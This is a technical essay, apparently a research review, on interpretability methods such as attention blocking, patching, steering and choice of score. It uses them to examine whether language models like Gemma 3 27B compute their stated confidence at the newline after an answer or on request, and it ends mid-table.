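Backup heads are less of a problem for a wide block than for the removal of a single head. If a backup gets the product's identity through the same by→Music link, blocking that link in every head also stops the backup, as long as the window includes its layer. In GPT-2 small, the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues altered are in layer 9, and the backups they tested are in layers 10 and 11. Blocking the relevant link in layers 9 to 11 would stop those backups from reading the name, but blocking it only in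 layer 9 would not. The same applies to layers 18 and 20 in Chinchilla. Floro and Benedetto's blocks covered only two or three heads per model, so they were much more vulnerable to this problem.

Self-repair also can't restore information that never arrives. It might preserve a general preference for "Apple" over other companies, but it can't keep the answers right for both Beats Music and Xbox Live. If the answers stay right across many different prompts, some route for the information stayed open, perhaps through a relay token. Any backup component that helped must have used that route.

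To check a null result for compensation, researchers can measure the direct effect of every later component at the reader in the untouched and blocked runs. If none of these effects changes more than it does under a control block, compensation is unlikely, although many changes too small to detect could still add up. If the effects of a few components change more than that, researchers can pin those components in the blocked run and see whether the missing effect appears. Pinning also disturbs the network, so they should pin the same components in the control run too.

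## Measuring effects on a quantity the model states

Even if a block cuts off every route the information could take and nothing compensates, it can appear to have no effect because the score doesn't detect the loss. For "Beats Music is owned by", measuring how strongly the model still prefers "Apple" largely avoids this problem. Confidence is harder to score because the signal inside the model may differ slightly from question to question, while the stated confidence is limited to a few tokens and is usually one of the same ones.

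### A graded signal in a few tokens

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common ones made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini stated a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases but was right in only 79% of those. The ratings still carried some information about whether an answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74 to 88% of the time, depending on the model (counting ties as half).

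Small models can do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. On the same questions, linear probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well (60 to 80% on the measure above). The models' activations therefore contained information about correctness that hardly appeared in their stated confidence.

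When ratings cluster at the top of the scale, a block that makes the model more confident can't raise them. A block that makes it less confident may also have no visible effect. Suppose a model chooses only between 9 and 8, and a block reduces the lead of 9 over 8 by 4 logits. If the lead was 2, the probability of 9 falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and the model switches to 8. If the lead was 10, the probability of 9 falls from 0.99995 to 0.998, and the output barely changes. Kumaran and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect of this kind in their swap experiments with one model, which chose the top class about 92% of the time.

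Changing the scale helps only a little. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near 100. Ratings from 0 to 20 distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better than ratings from 0 to 100 in every model, while a scale from 0 to 5 did worst.

### Three scores for the same block

Suppose a model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. For one question, it gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 5. After a block, these probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The top digit is still 9, so the change rate counts this question as unchanged. But the expected value, which is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, has fallen:

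$$0.5 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.9$$

$$0.4 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 = 7.5$$

The logit difference also falls, from 0.71 to 0.29 if we count only these three digits. If every question behaved like this one, the change rate would be zero however large the sample.

The change rate can also overstate a small effect. If the probabilities are 0.41 for 9, 0.40 for 8 and 0.19 for 5, a tiny disturbance can swap the first two. The model then answers 8 instead of 9, which counts as a full change, although the expected value has fallen by only 0.01.

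The table compares the three scores in these two cases and in two more. In the last two rows, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for 7 and 0.25 each for 5 and 9, and the block moves 0.1 from 7 to one of the other digits.

| Effect of the block | Top digit changes? | Logit difference | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 moves from 9 to 5 | No | 0.71 → 0.29 | 7.9 → 7.5 |
| Near-tie between 9 and 8 flips | Yes | 0.40 → 0.36 | 7.84 → 7.83 |
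| 0.1 moves from 7 up to 9 | No | 0.69 → 0.30 | 7.0 → 7.2 |
| 0.1 moves from 7 down to 5 | No | 0.69 → 0.30 | 7.0 → 6.8 |

Only the expected value shows the direction of a change. The other two scores, the change rate and the logit difference, measure how far the model has moved from its original answer and treat all other digits as equally wrong. Kumaran and colleagues report only these two in their blocking experiments, so their results don't show whether blocking the final token from reading the newline made the model more or less confident.

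In other experiments, they also report a change in confidence, using the midpoint of the top-ranked class's range as the confidence value (0.85 for "Highly likely", for example). This measure does show the direction of an effect, but it changes only when the top class changes, so it would have missed the first case in the table.

The change rate also depends on how many questions are close to a tie. Some of the ratings that changed under the control block may have been near-ties. A block that slightly lowered confidence on every question might change about as many ratings as the control, making the two look the same. Heimersheim and Nanda add that such a score may make one component look responsible for the whole effect because it pushes the model over the threshold.

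When scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to the share of flipped predictions. Logits can show effects that probabilities don't. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that a component may lower an answer's logit without noticeably changing its probability after the softmax, because that probability was already near zero.

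But this sensitivity can mislead us when the answer is a number on a scale. Suppose a block lowers the logits of 0, 1 and 2 by 3 each, when their probabilities were already negligible. The average over the nine alternatives falls by 1, so the logit difference rises by 1, although the rating is practically unaffected. If the logit of the answer, 9, also fell by 1, the logit difference would stay the same, so it helps to check the individual logits too. General damage to the model also moves the logit difference, because it makes the probabilities more even.

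The expected value can also fail to show an effect. It barely moves when the model strongly prefers one digit, as in the case where 9 led by 10 logits, and it stays the same when the probabilities spread evenly in both directions.

The most serious problem is that averaging over questions can hide an effect. Suppose the model's expected confidence is 9 on half of the questions and 3 on the other half, and the model loses all its information about the individual question when attention is blocked. It might then give a typical rating of 6 every time. The average confidence is 6 both before and after the block, so the average shift is zero even though the ratings have lost all their information about the questions. To avoid this, researchers can average the absolute shifts, or analyse questions with high and low initial confidence separately.

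### Numbers that take several tokens

On a scale from 0 to 100, many models produce a number such as 95 one digit at a time. The probability of 95 is then

$$P(95) = P(9) \times P(5 \mid 9)$$

where the second factor is the probability of 5 after the model has already written 9. In their experiments with this scale, Kumaran and colleagues compare the complete numbers, but they compute the change rate and the logit difference from the first digit. A drop from 99 to 90 leaves both of these unaffected if the preference for the first digit stays the same, while a rise from 89 to 90 counts as a change. The number 100 is a particular problem because it starts with 1. A model that moves from 95 to 100 appears to have abandoned 9 for 1, and an expected value based on first digits alone would put 100 below 20.

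The second digit is also hard to interpret because the model uses the first digit to predict it. Kumaran and colleagues note that the second digit can change because of the intervention itself or because the first digit changed. We can separate these effects by forcing the same first digit in the blocked and unblocked runs and then comparing the second digits.

If we block only the final colon from attending to the answer, the first digit the model writes can still attend to it. The second digit could then reflect information that the block was supposed to keep out, so we have to extend the block to every digit the model writes before the number is complete.

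When digits are separate tokens, we can calculate the expected value of the whole number by continuing the prompt with each possible first digit and multiplying the probabilities, including the extra step for 100. It's simpler to use a scale from 0 to 9, where each rating is a single token, as Kumaran and colleagues do in their short prompt. They also reworded their verbal classes so that each starts with a different token. But in Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary, even a single digit takes two tokens if there's a space before it, which is presumably why they tell the model in the short prompt not to write a space.

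### One patch, two verdicts

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studies a different stated quantity, the language of a text, and shows how much the choice of score can matter. It builds on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which identified directions in the residual stream whose contents a model can report. That paper found that information is more present in these directions when a task requires the model to use it flexibly, but left open how the information gets there.

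The information might already be at the position where the model answers, with a gate that controls whether the model can report it. Or attention might bring the information there when the task calls for it. To test this, Mazaheri gave models a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a passage in one of the languages and one of five instructions. The table below uses a Japanese passage as an example.

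| Prompt type | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Name the language of the passage | Japanese |
| Flexible | Give the symbol for the language of the passage | K |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | V |
| Automatic | Continue the passage | The next sentence |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No |

All five prompts include the table of languages. Printing the language names in only one of the two compared prompts would have inflated the main effect by about 26%, because only that prompt would have contained the correct label.

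Mazaheri measured how reportable the language was with a Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the lens has a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a small change in that layer's vector affects the final vector on average. Multiplying the layer's vector $h_\ell$ by this matrix, normalising the result and applying the model's usual output matrix $W_U$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

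$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

We can then see how high "Japanese" ranks among Qwen3.6-27B's 248,320 tokens. If $n$ tokens rank above it and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, two possible scores are

$$R = 1 - \frac{n}{V-1}, \qquad L = -\log_{10}(1+n)$$

The percentile score $R$ changes little among the top ranks. In one control prompt with a Korean passage, "Korean" ranked 1,155th at layer 45 and the top tokens were words for "sentence", but the percentile score for "Korean" was still 0.9953. Moving from there to first place would add only 0.005 to $R$, but 3.06 to the logarithmic score $L$. Moving from 101,155th to 100,001st would also add 0.005 to $R$, but only 0.005 to $L$. The logarithmic score is better suited to an output because only tokens near the top have a realistic chance of being chosen.

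A linear probe could decode the language at the answer position in every prompt type tested, including the control, with accuracy from 0.58 to 0.81. A probe trained on shuffled labels reached 0.09. But the language ranked higher in the lens when the task required it. Its average percentile score was 0.089 higher in the flexible prompt than in the control, although the model answered 94% of each correctly.

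To find out where this reportable form comes from, Mazaheri patched an activation from a donor prompt in another language into the answer position, then used the lens to measure how far the donor's language had risen three to five layers later. With the logarithmic score, patching the residual stream at layer 39 had an effect 24.8 to 37.8 times the largest one below a window that starts around layer 36. The range covers four ways of pairing donors with targets. With the percentile score, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.7, and every confidence interval included 1. A researcher who used only the percentile score would have concluded that layer 39 was no different from the early layers.

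The estimate of attention's contribution also depends on the score. At layer 39, patching the attention output alone had 85% of the effect of patching the whole stream on the logarithmic score, but nearly all of it on the percentile score. On both scores, the MLP output at that layer worked against the donor's language. The peak was about seven times as pronounced in the flexible prompt as in the control. This fits the view that attention brings the language to the answer position when it is needed, though Mazaheri couldn't find the route from the passage and doesn't rule out a gate on that route.

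### From the readout to the answer

A patch can change the lens output without changing the model's answer, so Mazaheri also ran a behavioural test. Suppose the target passage is Japanese and the donor passage is Turkish, and the target's table pairs Japanese with K and Turkish with Z. If the patch transfers the language and leaves the rest of the task intact, the model should look up Turkish in the target's table and answer Z. The score is the share of answers that give the donor language's symbol, minus the average share for the other wrong symbols. A patch that only scrambles the answer should score about zero.

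Across 150 pairs, patching the last 12 positions had no detectable effect up to layer 33. The score was 7 to 11 points at layer 36 and 23 to 40 points at layers 39 to 45. From layer 48 on, accuracy on the original task fell to about 20%, so the patch probably replaced most of the computation, not just the language. Gemma-4-31B, which has 62 layers, showed an effect of 11 to 17 points at layer 37, about the same relative depth.

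When Mazaheri patched only the final position in Qwen, the score rose by 2.5 points, which was within the noise. But on a continuous measure of the model's preference, the predicted symbol gained 0.55 relative to the other wrong symbols, with a confidence interval well above zero. The patch therefore had a measurable effect on the model's preferences even though counting answers gave a null result.

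The result for Llama-3.1-8B isn't evidence for or against the window. The model solved only 61% of the flexible prompts before any patching, and at every layer where the patch had a significant effect, accuracy fell to 34% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With starting accuracy this low, the experiment can't distinguish a transferred language from a disrupted computation.

A large change in an internal score can come with little change in the model's answers. At layer 39 in Qwen, Mazaheri patched the whole residual stream, the attention output or a single head in the same 80 trials. All three patches raised the lens score for the donor's language by nearly the same amount (1.63 to 1.83 on the logarithmic score), but their effects on the preference for the predicted answer differed 7.4-fold. Patching the stream produced that answer in 29 of the 80 trials, patching the attention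 output in one, and patching the head in none. These figures come from a single way of pairing donors with targets, but the gap is too large to treat the lens as a measure of what the model uses.

### When a zero counts as evidence

Before we treat a zero effect as evidence, we need a positive control for the score. One option is to steer the model's confidence by smaller and smaller amounts on the same questions and find where the score stops responding. A null result then excludes only effects above that size, provided the sample is large enough to detect them. This check has to include the final output, because a score that works well inside the network may be only weakly related to the answer.

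The ratings also need room to move in both directions. If the model answers nearly every question with a 9, and 9 has a wide lead over the other digits, we learn little from an effect of zero. Researchers can select questions with a range of ratings and a moderate lead for the top digit, as long as they do so before seeing the effects of the block.

Finally, the score has to match the claim. "Not routed here" is a claim about information that differs between questions, so a uniform drop in confidence doesn't refute it and an unchanged average doesn't support it. We can test the claim by comparing the expected confidence on each question before the block ($x$) and after it ($y$), and fitting a line:

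$$y = a + bx$$

If every rating drops by half a point, the intercept $a$ is −0.5 and the slope $b$ stays at 1, so the model distinguishes between questions as well as before. If a block pulls ratings of 9 and 3 to 8 and 4, the average is still 6, but $b$ falls to 0.67. If every question gets the same rating, $b$ is 0. A control block will probably lower $b$ a little too, so a null result is supported when the two blocks' slopes differ by less than a margin chosen in advance.

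## Experiments on how models produce a stated confidence

When a model rates its own answer as "Highly likely" to be correct, it must compute that rating at some token position and in some layer. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, presented a detailed attempt to locate this computation at ICML 2026. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers. Its weights are public, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the experiments.

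The experiments compare two hypotheses. Under cached retrieval, the model computes its confidence while it processes the answer, stores the result nearby, and reads it out when asked for a rating. Under just-in-time computation, the model computes its confidence only after the prompt asks for a rating, by going back to the question and the answer.

### The layout of the prompt

In the first of two sessions, Gemma answered questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In the second, the researchers put each question and Gemma's own answer into a new prompt and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The long version of this prompt lists ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). It ends with a colon, and the next token begins the name of a class. The table lists the positions that matter, in order.

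| Position | Where it is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer colon | Just before the answer | The model predicts the answer's first token here |
| Last answer token | End of the answer | First token that can depend on the whole answer |
| PANL | Newline right after the answer | Suspected store of confidence |
| PANL+1 | Next token | Main control |
| First confidence colon | Inside the instructions | Second control |
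| CC | Last token of the prompt | The model predicts its rating here |

PANL comes before the instructions, so the causal mask prevents it from attending to them. Its vector would be the same if the instructions asked for a French translation of the answer instead. If PANL contains information about confidence, the model computed it without access to the request for a rating. The only earlier hint of the task is the prompt's opening sentence, which introduces a question and an answer that the model gave earlier. That sentence doesn't mention confidence, though it might encourage some evaluation of the answer. A follow-up from the same group, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), studies the same newline in a prompt that then asks the model to verify the answer.

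The second session was necessary because the first session's prompt began with instructions about confidence, so a signal after the answer could have been a response to those instructions. The paper concludes that confidence emerges "automatically during answer generation", but in the second session Gemma only reads its finished answer, so the interventions test what happens during reading. The ratings from the two sessions were similar but not the same, with a correlation of 0.63.

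Gemma's ratings are informative enough to study. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. When its answers were grouped by similar ratings, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.12 on average. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time.

### Steering and patching

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added a multiple of this vector, or of its negative, at one position and layer:

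$$\tilde{r}^{\,\ell} = r^{\ell} + \alpha v^{\ell}$$

They scaled $v$ to 3% of the residual vector's length and multiplied it by an $\alpha$ of 2 or 5, which shifted the activation by 6% or 15% of its length.

Steering at PANL moved the rating in the intended direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At CC, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no such effect at PANL+1 or at the first confidence colon. The researchers tested every layer from 20 to 35 but only layers 40, 50 and 61 after that, so the true peak at CC could be slightly later.

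They treat the earlier peak at PANL as evidence for cached retrieval, but the architecture partly explains why it comes earlier. A change at PANL can affect the rating only if attention carries it to another token in a later layer, whereas a change at CC is already in the vector from which the model predicts its rating. Any position that supplies CC with information will therefore stop affecting the rating at an earlier layer than CC does. The difference between PANL and PANL+1 is better evidence, because the architecture does not explain why one of two neighbouring tokens would matter and the other would not.

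The patching experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages over 100 other trials, which lowered Gemma's confidence, and then restored the original vector at a single position and layer. It used only questions with high confidence ratings, because low ratings have little room to fall. Restoring PANL at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring PANL+1 recovered −1.4%, meaning confidence fell slightly further.

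If averaging the answer lowered Gemma's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, restoring PANL would bring it back to about 0.6. PANL's vector is therefore sufficient for a clear improvement, but about three quarters of the loss remains. The partial recovery isn't surprising, since all the other tokens after the answer, including CC, could still read the averaged answer.

### Ablation and swaps

The researchers also removed information about the individual question by replacing the vector at a given position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. They ran 400 trials per layer and position. Replacing the vector at PANL or CC disrupted the confidence ratings, but replacing it at PANL+1 did not.

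Kumaran and colleagues argue that this average doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". But they also show that a linear probe can decode the stated confidence from PANL, and a linear probe's output for an average of vectors is the average of its outputs for each one. The probe would therefore decode a middling confidence from the averaged vector. Gemma may do the same and give a middling rating, or the ablation may disrupt its computation in some other way. The change rate doesn't distinguish these possibilities, though either would show that the rating depended on information specific to the question.

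Neither patching nor ablation shows whether PANL carries confidence or just the content of the answer. To distinguish these, the researchers swapped PANL's vector between questions. They used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials as recipients, and gave each one a vector from a high-confidence donor and, separately, one from a low-confidence donor. Swaps between trials of similar confidence served as the control. They matched donors and recipients on question and answer length.

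Vectors from low-confidence donors lowered high ratings, and vectors from high-confidence donors raised low ones, in both cases by more than the control swaps did. The effect at PANL peaked at layer 26. Swaps at CC had a similar effect in later layers, and swaps at PANL+1 had none. (Only 221 low-confidence trials were available, so the researchers used some of them more than once.)

They conclude that PANL encodes more than features of the content that correlate with confidence. I don't think the controls support this. Suppose PANL encodes how obscure the question's subject is, and the model later converts that into a rating. A vector from an obscure question would then lower the rating of a familiar one, while a swap between two familiar questions would change little. Both effects match the reported results. Matching donors and recipients on subject obscurity would help to exclude this explanation.

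The researchers also checked whether steering, patching and ablation had produced abnormal activations. The altered vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The changes were about as large at PANL+1, where they didn't affect the rating, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect at PANL. But the high similarity is weak evidence that the altered vectors were normal. Vectors from two different questions nearly always have a similarity of at least 0.997 at these positions, so this measure is probably insensitive to differences that matter for confidence.

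### What the vector at the newline contains

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 trials and could decode the stated confidence from PANL in earlier layers than from CC. This order is more informative than the order of the steering peaks because the architecture doesn't require it. CC could have attended to the answer in the same early layers as PANL.

A simple account of stated confidence is that the model reports the probability it gave its answer while writing it. To test this, the researchers recorded the log-probability of each answer token from the first session and computed six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Each measure alone explained between 2.5% (the maximum) and 10.1% (the minimum) of the variance in stated confidence. All six together explained 10.0%, so they contain largely the same information.

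The researchers then added PANL's activations to a regression that already included these measures. The share of variance that only the activations explain is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The additional variance explained by PANL reached 38% at layer 40, raising the regression's total from about 10% to about 48%. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe on PANL's activations alone explains about 75%. The difference is probably because the researchers tuned the penalty that limits overfitting in one analysis and fixed it in the other. If so, 38% understates how much information about confidence PANL contains. But layer 40 is well above the layers where steering and swaps at PANL had the largest effects, so Gemma may not use all of that information.

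From this, the researchers infer that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. The result does show that stated confidence isn't just a readout of these six measures. But all six concern only the answer Gemma wrote, and leave out the probability it assigned to other answers and how often it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly. PANL might encode a simple measure of this kind.

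The evaluation also may not be a good guide to correctness. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (75% against 71% on the pairwise measure above). *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a circuit that inflates stated confidence responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws a similar distinction from experiments in which models could decline to answer. These findings are compatible with the probing result, because a vector can predict the confidence a model will state without predicting whether its answer is right.

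The answer colon provides another test of the simple account. Gemma predicts the first token of its answer there, so the signals that produced the answer should be available at that position. Steering, patching and ablation at the answer colon affected the rating no more than they did at PANL+1, and probes explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence.

This null result may not extend to multiple-choice questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a companion study, gave the same Gemma model a question with answer options and probed its activations at the colon before the answer. These activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than another, calibrated measure of confidence did alone. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, found almost nothing. Gemma can apparently evaluate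 the options before it answers when they are in the prompt.

### Blocking attention in two prompts

None of these interventions shows which tokens get information from which others. Kumaran and colleagues therefore blocked attention to test whether CC gets information directly from the question and answer, whether it gets information from PANL, and where PANL gets its information. They first used the long prompt, in which more than a hundred tokens separate PANL from CC. They then wrote a short prompt that replaces all the instructions after the answer with a single-line request for a digit from 0 to 9. Gemma's ratings remained usable, with an average gap of 0.17 between confidence and accuracy and a pairwise score of 68%.

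The table gives the change rate for each block. For the short prompt, the last column gives the centres of the 12-layer windows with the largest effects.

| Prompt | Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | CC→PANL+1 (control) | about 10% | not stated |
| Long | CC→question, answer or both | about 10% | all |
| Long | CC→PANL | no effect | not stated |
| Long | all later tokens→PANL | 20% | not stated |
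| Long | all later tokens→last answer token | 50% | not stated |
| Long | the same, but PANL can still read it | 20% | not stated |
| Long | all later tokens→whole answer | 70% | not stated |
| Long | the same, but PANL can still read it | 40% | not stated |
| Short | CC→PANL+1 (control) | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Short | CC→question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Short | CC→PANL | about 21% | 30–36 |
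| Short | PANL→last answer token or whole answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

In the long prompt, the researchers blocked CC from reading the question and answer "across all layers". This most naturally means all 62 layers at once, but it could also mean that they moved a window through the whole network. Their methods section mentions only "a specified layer range", and they don't give a range when describing the other long-prompt blocks.

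In the short prompt, each window blocks twelve layers, so the blocked layers extend beyond the centres in the table. Windows centred on layers 30 to 36 cover roughly layers 24 to 41, where CC could be reading PANL. Those centred on layers 22 to 28 cover roughly layers 16 to 33, where PANL could be reading the answer. The two ranges overlap by about ten layers. The researchers put the gap between the two effects at 6 to 8 layers. Since all the windows have the same width, this gap is still reasonable evidence that PANL tends to read the answer before CC reads PANL, but it doesn't establish that the first transfer ends before the second begins.

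The table supports the relay explanation that Kumaran and colleagues give for the null result on CC→PANL in the long prompt. Blocking every later token from reading PANL, which also blocks the relays, changed 20% of the ratings. In the short prompt, which removes most of the possible relays, blocking the direct link alone changed about twice as many ratings as the control. However, the control they describe for the long prompt blocks only one link. A control of matching size would block all later tokens from reading PANL+1.

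Blocking attention to the answer had the largest effects. When no later token could attend to the last answer token, half of the ratings changed. When only PANL could attend to it, 20% changed. Information about that token could then reach CC only through PANL, and this route was enough to prevent three fifths of the changes. PANL may pass on less of this information when no attention is blocked.

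Leaving PANL's links open had less effect when the block covered the whole answer. The change rate fell only from 70% to 40%, even though PANL could attend to every answer token. Other tokens may normally take information from the answer directly. But the block was also very broad, and if it prevented the answer tokens from attending to one another, the information PANL received from them was degraded.

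In the short prompt, blocking PANL's attention to only the last answer token had about the same effect as blocking its attention to the whole answer. Most of what PANL takes from the answer therefore seems to be available at the answer's last token, much as Geva and colleagues found for the last token of a subject's name.

The researchers regard the null result for CC→question and answer, which they found in both prompts, as ruling out just-in-time computation at CC.

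### Other prompts, datasets and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100, and with questions from BigMath (a set of mathematics problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge). PANL affected the ratings in each case, but PANL+1 didn't. The researchers didn't vary the wording within each format or ask the model to respond in a confident or hesitant manner. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) partly addresses wording. It extracted a confidence direction at the last token of the prompt, the counterpart of CC, and found it robust to changes in the rating scale. This result doesn't show whether PANL is equally robust.

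Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, showed the same pattern as Gemma. Steering, patching, ablation and swaps affected the ratings more at PANL and CC than at PANL+1, and the effects at CC appeared in later layers. Steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma, possibly because Qwen rarely used the extreme classes and the researchers had to build its steering vectors from answers rated "Likely" and "Unlikely". Activations for these two ratings probably differ less than those for "Almost certain" and "No chance", which would make the vectors noisier. The Qwen results don't include attention blocking, so the evidence about which token gets information from which comes from Gemma.

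Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI, was the most interesting exception. It writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In the confidence prompt, this reasoning appears between the question and the final answer, and PANL is the newline after the whole response.

The researchers corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, then restored the original vector at PANL. This recovered a substantial part of Magistral's confidence, while restoring the vector at PANL+1 recovered none. Swaps at PANL also moved the ratings towards the donor's confidence, mainly by raising low ratings. But ablating PANL had no more effect than ablating PANL+1.

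An insensitive score is unlikely to explain this null result. Although most of Magistral's ratings are at the top of the scale, the researchers used the 200 trials with the lowest confidence and the 200 with the highest, and ablating CC clearly disrupted the ratings. They propose that the reasoning gives confidence information another route to CC. When they probed ten positions along the reasoning, confidence became easier to decode towards the end, and at the last token the probe did about as well as at PANL. If CC can get the same information from there, ablating PANL alone would not disrupt the ratings.

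Patching would still reveal PANL's contribution, because that experiment corrupted the reasoning too. The probes show that the reasoning contains the information, but not that CC reads it. Blocking CC from reading the reasoning while also ablating PANL would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, CC in Magistral can get confidence information from tokens before PANL, whereas in Gemma, blocking CC from reading those tokens had no detectable effect.

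## Do the null results rule out computing confidence on request?

Kumaran and colleagues use Gemma's null result for CC→question and answer to reject just-in-time computation, but they attribute two other null results in the same paper to redundancy. Whether they can justify treating the first result differently depends partly on their other evidence, which is stronger than the result of any single blocking experiment.

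### The case for cached retrieval

PANL comes before the request for a rating, so the model computed whatever PANL contributes to the rating before reading that request. Steering, patching and swaps all changed the rating when applied at PANL, but none did at the next token. These methods have different weaknesses. For example, steering may push the model along a direction it never uses, whereas a swap inserts a vector that the model produced itself. It is unlikely that separate flaws would make all three methods work at the same newline. Steering also worked at the last token of the answer but not at the first, as we'd expect if the model evaluates the answer after reading all of it.

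Blocking attention shows that CC depends on reading PANL in the short prompt, but it does not seem to depend on reading the question or answer directly in either prompt. CC therefore appears to retrieve an evaluation that already exists.

Anyone who defends just-in-time computation has to explain why a newline with no content of its own affects the rating while its neighbour doesn't. The best explanation is probably that PANL holds a summary of the answer, which the model evaluates at later tokens on request. The swap controls don't exclude this explanation, but it still implies that the model prepares something useful before the request. The positive results therefore make it hard to believe that all the relevant work happens after the request. Kumaran and colleagues need the null results to show that none of it does.

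### Two null results in one prompt

In the long prompt, blocking attention from CC to the question and answer gave a null result, as did blocking attention from CC to PANL. Kumaran and colleagues write that the first result "rules out" just-in-time computation, but they attribute the second to relays among the template tokens between PANL and CC.

But those tokens can attend to the answer too. If they can mask CC's use of PANL, they can also mask its use of the answer. PANL could also relay the answer to CC.

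The independent evidence that PANL matters doesn't justify the difference, because the same kind of evidence supports a hidden route from the answer even more strongly. Hiding PANL from all later tokens changed 20% of the ratings, while hiding the answer from them changed 70%. Kumaran and colleagues would agree that the answer's information reaches CC indirectly. But blocking CC→answer can't settle the important question, which is whether any token after the request evaluates the answer along the way.

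They also attribute their third null result, from ablating PANL in Magistral, to redundancy. So they discount the two null results that count against cached retrieval and accept the one that supports it. They have a separate reason in each case, but under a consistent standard all three would remain open until the alternative routes had been tested with a joint block.

Their best reply comes from the short prompt, which removes most of the relays. If relays had hidden both links, this should have exposed both, but only the block on CC→PANL changed more ratings than the control did (about 21%). That block also serves as a positive control for the block on CC→question and answer, because both use the same reader, score and window width. CC is therefore unlikely to get much of the information it uses directly from the answer.

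The comparison isn't quite even, though, because shortening the instructions removes most of PANL's relays but leaves PANL, the answer's most obvious relay, in place. CC might read both PANL and the answer, and PANL alone might be enough when the answer is blocked. Blocking both links together would test this. If CC can fall back on the answer, the joint block should change clearly more than 21% of the ratings, but Kumaran and colleagues don't report this test. Each block in the short prompt also covers only 12 layers, so CC can still read the answer in the other 50.

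Kumaran and colleagues raise some of these reservations themselves. In the appendix, they warn that "null results should be interpreted cautiously", because information may have moved before the blocked layers. In their limitations, they claim only to exclude just-in-time computation "at CC". They drop that qualification in their conclusion, though they also describe cached retrieval there as "the dominant rather than the sole computational pathway". The objections about PANL as a relay and the missing joint block are inferences from their reported results, as are those below about instruction tokens and the size of the effects.

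### On-request computation before the last token

Kumaran and colleagues define just-in-time computation as computation at the last token of the prompt, but nothing in the architecture requires it to happen there. In the long prompt, nearly all of the instruction tokens after PANL can attend to the request, the question and the answer, and the model has 62 layers at each of these tokens to process that information.

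The tokens in "how likely the answer above is to be correct" could attend to the answer and compute the confidence, which CC would then read from them. The model would be computing its confidence on request in any ordinary sense, but CC would never need to read the answer. We know that tokens can do this kind of work for later ones. In the small letter-counting model that Huang and colleagues studied, one token computed the count and the colon only read it.

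The controls are weak evidence against the model computing confidence on request. Steering had no effect at PANL+1, but that position is at the very start of the instructions, where the model has processed almost none of the request, so we wouldn't expect an on-request evaluation there. The first confidence colon is a better test because it comes after the list of classes, and steering had no effect there either. However, if dozens of instruction tokens hold similar judgements, changing one of them may have no effect. Probes can decode confidence at that colon, but we'd expect that whether the evaluation was copied from PANL or computed at the colon.

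The short prompt leaves fewer tokens for such a computation, but roughly ten still lie between the word "Confidence" and CC. We also don't know how many ratings would change in this prompt if no later token could attend to the answer, so we can't tell how much of the total effect the 21% represents.

### What the broad blocks imply

The broad blocks in the long prompt are more informative because each one covers all later tokens, including the relays. Information from the answer can reach them through PANL or by another route. Hiding PANL closes the first route, letting only PANL read the answer closes the second, and hiding the answer from everything after it closes both.

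| Route closed | Last answer token | Whole answer |
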